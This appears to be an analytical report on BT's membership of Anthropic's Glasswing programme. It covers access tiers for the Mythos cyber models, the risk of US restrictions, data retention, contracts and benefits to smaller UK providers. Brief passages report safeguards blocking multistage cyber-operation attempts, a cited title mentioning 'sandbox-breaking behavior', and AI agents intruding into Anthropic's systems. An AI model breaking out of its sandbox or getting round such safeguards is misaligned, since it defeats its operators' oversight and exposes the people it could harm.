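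Some large British banks used OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber instead of Mythos. BT could do the same, or fall back on other Anthropic models. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic lets customers use its generally available models to find flaws in source code they own, but blocks most other security work. Critical infrastructure operators can also apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier of the verification programme.

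If BT dropped to a lower access tier, it would mainly lose the ability to simulate attacks. Anthropic tested its Opus 5.5 model on ten complex, multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access, and 34 with Red Team Access, the middle tier. These models would be useful if BT lost its Specialized status but kept Anthropic as a supplier, though not if a US order covered all of them.

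Refusing the best tool would also have a drawback. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had escaped every other frontier model the firm tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because it comes from an anonymous customer through Anthropic, which sells the model. If it held for BT's code, though, staying out of Glasswing would leave those flaws in place without bringing a British model any closer.

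Supporters may take some comfort from the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because free versions spread around the world. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), an article by the British law firm Bristows, draws the comparison with AI models but notes two differences. Anthropic can cut off a user at once because it runs the model itself, and the most advanced models usually need data-centre hardware. But open models are catching up, so BT may eventually be able to run an equivalent on its own machines, though by then attackers could too.

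On balance, the supporters' reply is convincing for ordinary searches for flaws, which BT can interrupt and resume, but weaker in an emergency. If attackers were already exploiting a newly discovered flaw, BT might need the best model that same day to find the same mistake elsewhere in its code. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a comment that a blunt restriction could "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams".

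### Losing a scanner and losing part of the network

How much a US order could hurt BT depends mostly on what BT uses the model for. If BT uses Mythos only to search code and test copies of its systems, losing it would not interrupt phone calls, but new searches would stop and engineers would have to finish checking existing reports without it.

Losing access to an AI model would be far more serious if it ran part of the network, for example by deciding how to route traffic or restarting equipment after a fault. If the model stopped responding, customers might notice within minutes. BT would need another system ready to take over, or staff who still knew how to do the work by hand. Nothing BT has published about Glasswing suggests that it uses Mythos this way.

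Some uses fall between the two, and the model can become essential to them without anyone deciding that it should. Many Glasswing members have the model check new code before they release it. If BT made that check compulsory and then lost the model, it would have to delay its software updates, including security patches, or release them without the check. Similarly, if BT used a model to filter its security alerts and then lost it, analysts might suddenly face thousands of unsorted alerts.

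This distinction weakens the critics' argument against the membership BT has described, but it also gives BT a reason to track where its engineers build the model into daily work.

### Trusting Anthropic with code and findings

Anthropic's data retention is another risk. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to watch for misuse, so its systems might hold up to a month of BT's code and findings at any time.

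Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep this data in cloud systems they control while it runs automated checks for misuse. It calls this arrangement Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says that until this is available, eligible customers whose existing agreements bar it from retaining data can keep those agreements. BT has not said which arrangement applies to it.

An October incident showed that the risk is real, though the damage was limited. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed source code, model weights or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking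 its rules for security researchers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet.

If Anthropic's account is right, the intruders did not reach the data that would matter most to BT. But they got in through another company's software, so BT needs to know about Anthropic's suppliers as well as Anthropic.

Members might also worry about what Anthropic shares with the US government. Chatham House notes that the company's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States, and there is no evidence that Anthropic gives the agency members' findings. But a British operator could reasonably ask Anthropic for a written promise not to do so.

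UK law makes much of this BT's responsibility. The regulations that contain the 14-day patching rule also require providers to securely handle any data they share with suppliers, and to have written plans for ending a supplier's contract safely and for keeping the network running if a supply stops. Whether these duties cover a company that only scans code probably depends on what BT lets it see and do. BT would be sensible to assume the duties apply, given how sensitive the findings are.

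### What a contract and a fallback plan would need

No contract can oblige Anthropic to break US law, but it can set out who bears the cost if the US government restricts a model. Under standard terms, that is usually the customer. Bristows cites research from Queen Mary University of London which found that AI companies often treat a government order as an event outside their control. The company can then stop the service, while the customer usually still has to pay. Many companies also reserve the right to end the contract whenever they like.

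A large customer can often negotiate better terms. Bristows suggests asking for proper notice of a restriction, an obligation to look for ways round the disruption, and a quick return to service once the law allows it. The contract could also let the customer leave without penalty if its chosen model became unavailable, or pay less if it had to use a weaker one. BT might also require Anthropic to apply promptly for any export licence that would cover BT by name, since the organisations on the government's list were the first to get Mythos 5 back in June.

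The contract should also settle what Anthropic may keep, where it keeps it and when it must delete it, including after BT leaves. BT needs the right to pass findings to suppliers, Ofcom and the NCSC. In Glasswing's early weeks, confidentiality terms prevented members from sharing some information about serious flaws. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May after US congressman Josh Gottheimer complained, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

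A fallback plan would start with a list of every place where BT uses the model, including inside other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, advises companies to check their data restrictions, industry rules and promises to customers before moving work to a different model. BT could do those checks now, because it might have only a few hours after a US order restricting the model.

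BT should also store its findings, working exploits and triage notes on its own systems, so that its engineers can continue repairs without Anthropic. The programs that give the model its instructions and tools should work with at least one other model. Mary Mesaglio of Gartner, a research and consultancy firm, recommended this kind of flexible design after the June order. A second American model would protect BT if Anthropic had an outage or another dispute with the US government. To protect itself from a broader US order, BT would need a model that it could run on its own hardware, even if that model found fewer flaws.

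BT would then need to practise the change. It could switch Mythos off for a week, use the replacement to scan code with known flaws, and count how many it misses. It should also check that software updates still go out on time.

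## Whether customers and other UK organisations benefit

Most of BT's customers will never use Mythos or hear about a flaw it found. They benefit only if BT's work with the model results in a repair to a network they share, a patch from a supplier or a better security service. BT said in June that membership would protect its networks, its customers and the wider UK, but did not explain how.

### How the benefits could spread

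Repairs to shared systems would probably help the most people in Britain. If Mythos found a flaw in the software that other providers use to order and manage Openreach lines, and BT repaired it, those providers' customers would be safer without having to do anything. Clients of BT's managed security services would also benefit if BT repaired the tools its staff use to access clients' systems. BT has not publicly reported repairing any flaw it found through Glasswing, or said whether its membership covers Openreach.

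If BT found a flaw in a supplier's router or an open-source program, the benefit could spread further, because everyone who uses the product could install the patch. There is good evidence of this wider benefit for Glasswing as a whole, since Anthropic and the programme's members have released thousands of patches, some of which presumably protect British organisations outside the programme. But BT has not said that it reported a flaw to any supplier or open-source project. Any reports to open-source projects would also add to the work of volunteer maintainers.

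BT could also use Mythos in the security services it sells, but it would probably need Anthropic's permission. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members are now in the company's verification programme, which by default lets them use the models only on their own code, products and infrastructure. A company needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers. In an approved managed service, the company's own staff run the model, and customers receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. BT has not said whether it has applied. Glasswing's original terms are not public, so BT may have different permissions for the older models.

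Some BT customers may benefit from Anthropic's models through security tools that BT sells from other companies. These include tools from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Techzine reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft's security business are among the companies building Claude Opus 4.7 into their platforms, and Anthropic said in August that it was working with partners to add Mythos 5 to theirs. It is unclear whether the products BT sells use Claude. If they do, little of the benefit comes from BT's membership, because customers could get the same technology without BT.

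BT already shares some defences with its rivals. BT (2025) describes Share and Defend, a service it developed with the NCSC and other companies. The service sends internet providers near real-time information about malicious websites so that they can stop customers from reaching them. In less than a year, it blocked almost one billion early-stage attacks and attempts to visit scam sites. Share and Defend is separate from Glasswing, and a list of malicious websites is much easier to share than details of an unrepaired flaw.

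### The complaint about unequal access

Critics can object that Glasswing gave the best tool to companies that could already afford good security. Anthropic chose its June members by how much harm an attack on them could do, so a provider with a few thousand customers would have been unlikely to qualify. Yet Ofcom's April letter asked telecoms providers in general, not just large ones, to assess the risks from frontier AI.

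When BT launched security tools for small businesses in May, Jon James of BT Business said these firms faced the same complex threats as large enterprises "without the resources, expertise or budget to match". Small telecoms providers are often in the same position.

BT also gains commercially from its association with Anthropic. In the release that announced its membership, it described itself as one of the UK's leading providers of managed security services, and James, whose division sells those services, said businesses needed "trusted partners". A competitor outside Glasswing could not use the programme to advertise its own services.

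It is unclear how much business this has brought BT. On BT's November results call, Allison Kirkby gave two examples of how AI was helping the company, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… BT, Qualcomm, 6G*. Neither concerned security. One was software that summarises calls for call centre staff, and the other was an AI agent that had cut the time needed to write a complex bid from 14 person-weeks to three person-days.

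A repair protects people whatever BT's reasons for making it, so BT's commercial motive is not a strong objection. Unequal access is a more serious one. Starting with large operators made sense while Anthropic could supply only a few organisations, but small providers had to prepare for the same attackers with weaker tools.

### What a small provider could get by December 2026

Supporters reply that access has since widened. For example, a company might sell broadband to a few thousand homes over Openreach's lines, run its own routers and have written its own billing website. Without applying to any programme, it could use Anthropic's generally available models to review the website's code, look for flaws and sort security alerts.

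It could also have the code scanned by a Mythos model through Anthropic's Claude Security tool, which has used Mythos 5 since 21 August. The user sees the findings and suggested fixes but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes the tool as a public beta for customers on the Claude Enterprise plan. Anthropic charges only for the tokens a scan uses. The code has to be on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, or on a company's own copy of GitHub's software.

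To use Mythos directly, the provider could apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier of the verification programme. This tier includes Mythos 5.2 and is open to companies on the cheaper Team plan. It covers checking suspected flaws, analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. By early December, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two days.

The provider would have to confirm its identity, describe its security work and meet some security requirements, which from 15 December include a login method that resists phishing. A small company could probably do all this, but Anthropic does not promise to accept every applicant. In October, Anthropic said it also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access.

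Simulated attacks would be harder to arrange because they require Red Team Access. To get it, the provider would need a named testing team, background checks and evidence of the team's experience. A small provider would probably hire a testing firm instead, and that firm would have to submit its own application. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

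BT still has an advantage, because Glasswing members belong in Specialized Access, the highest tier, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify a newcomer for it. But Anthropic says most infrastructure operators doing defensive work do not need this tier, so a small provider may not lose much by being left out.

The gap in access was much smaller by December than in June, but the delay still mattered. Claude Security began using Mythos 5 about ten weeks after BT announced its membership, and the expanded verification programme opened about four months after the announcement. If Anthropic was right that defenders had only a short time to prepare, small providers missed much of it.

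Small providers may also have less to scan than BT. They probably buy most of their software and equipment, so they depend more on their suppliers' repairs than on their own access to Mythos. Open-source projects can now get help directly. Anthropic (2026) offered them free regular scans from its strongest models when it launched its Cyber Mission in October. In August, it had set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure their software. But it also said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

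Many small organisations have more basic problems. City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow* reported in April that only 1% of UK businesses held the Cyber Essentials certificate. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Telecoms Giant BT Offers Nationwide Cyber Training Programme* (2026), the NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. But the weaknesses it saw were familiar ones, such as default passwords and accidentally published login details, which a small provider can fix without Mythos.

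### Four million attacks a day

BT says it prevents four million cyber attacks a day. In its June release, it used the figure to show the scale of the threat but did not say what counts as an attack. ISPreview cautioned that many of the four million may be routine scans by botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices.

The figure cannot show what Mythos achieved, because BT was already citing that figure in May, before announcing its Glasswing membership. TelecomTV reported that BT gave about the same figure in October.

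In November BT published much larger numbers. It said malicious actors were making 1.4 billion scans a day across the UK, about 16,000 a second, and that scanning had risen by more than 500% in a year. In the headline of its release, BT (2026) called this a surge in "malicious activity", which sounds more alarming than scanning. A scan looks for devices or services that an attacker might be able to reach. It can come before an attack, but most scans probably don't lead to one.

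BT also said it was detecting about 28,000 active malicious scanners on its own networks, around a third more than in 2025. The number of scans therefore seems to have grown much faster than the number of scanners. That fits BT's explanation that AI and automation are contributing to the rise, since automation lets each scanner check more targets. The comparison is rough because the scan count covers the whole UK, while the scanner count covers only BT's networks.

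BT has also used other measures. In September 2024, it reported more than 200 million signals of potential attacks a day. That figure counts something different from today's four million, so the two don't show that attacks have fallen by 98%. In November 2025, BT reported that attackers were scanning each online device more than 4,000 times a day, according to SME Today's *BT Fights Back as Hackers Ramp Up 4,000 Daily Scans* (2025).

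Counts of scans, blocked attacks and successful breaches cannot be compared with each other. Suppose an automated program checks 1,000 of a company's internet addresses, finds three login pages and tries a stolen password on each. BT blocks all three attempts. The next day an employee types a password into a fake website, and an intruder uses it to get in. BT could count this as 1,000 scans, three blocked attacks and one breach, but the breach does nearly all the harm. If BT blocked six attempts the following week, its defences might have improved, or the attacker might have tried more often.

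The government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* found that 67% of medium-sized businesses and 74% of large ones had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year. These figures are shares of businesses rather than numbers of incidents, and they combine breaches with attacks, so they do not show how often intruders got in.

None of these figures measures what Mythos did, and BT could use the model very successfully without changing any of them. Attackers can still scan for a flaw after BT repairs it, so BT may block as many attempts as before. The repair matters when an attempt gets past BT's other defences but fails because the flaw is gone.

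### What BT has launched since joining

In October BT launched a managed security service built on Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and analyses security alerts from across an organisation's systems. BT's UK staff monitor customers' alerts and advise on threats. This could help a company that cannot afford its own round-the-clock security team, but monitoring alerts is different from searching code for unknown flaws.

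BT does not appear to have credited the service to Glasswing. Professional Security's *SOCaaS for Microsoft Sentinel* describes the service as the latest in a series of AI security products and mentions BT's earlier tools for small businesses. BT announced those tools, which use CrowdStrike's technology, before announcing that it had joined Glasswing. In its November results, BT listed Glasswing and the Microsoft service as separate achievements.

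On 26 November BT announced Cyber Prepared UK, a free training programme for small businesses. Participants will face simulated attacks, such as a criminal locking their files and demanding a ransom, and make decisions as the damage spreads to customers and finances. The first sessions are due in London, Newcastle and Birmingham in February 2027, with online training as an alternative.

The programme has the NCSC's support, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. ITPro's *BT teams up with tech industry big hitters* does not say what Anthropic will contribute. Neither ITPro nor IBTimes UK reports that BT credited the programme to Glasswing or that the training will use Mythos. Glasswing may have made it easier for BT and Anthropic to work together, but BT could have run this training without joining it.

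BT plans to deliver 100,000 hours of training by the end of 2028, which would be enough for 25,000 people if each took four hours. BT said in May that close to 1.8 million small and medium-sized businesses lacked even basic cyber protection. Even if every participant came from a different one of those businesses, the training would reach fewer than 2% of them.
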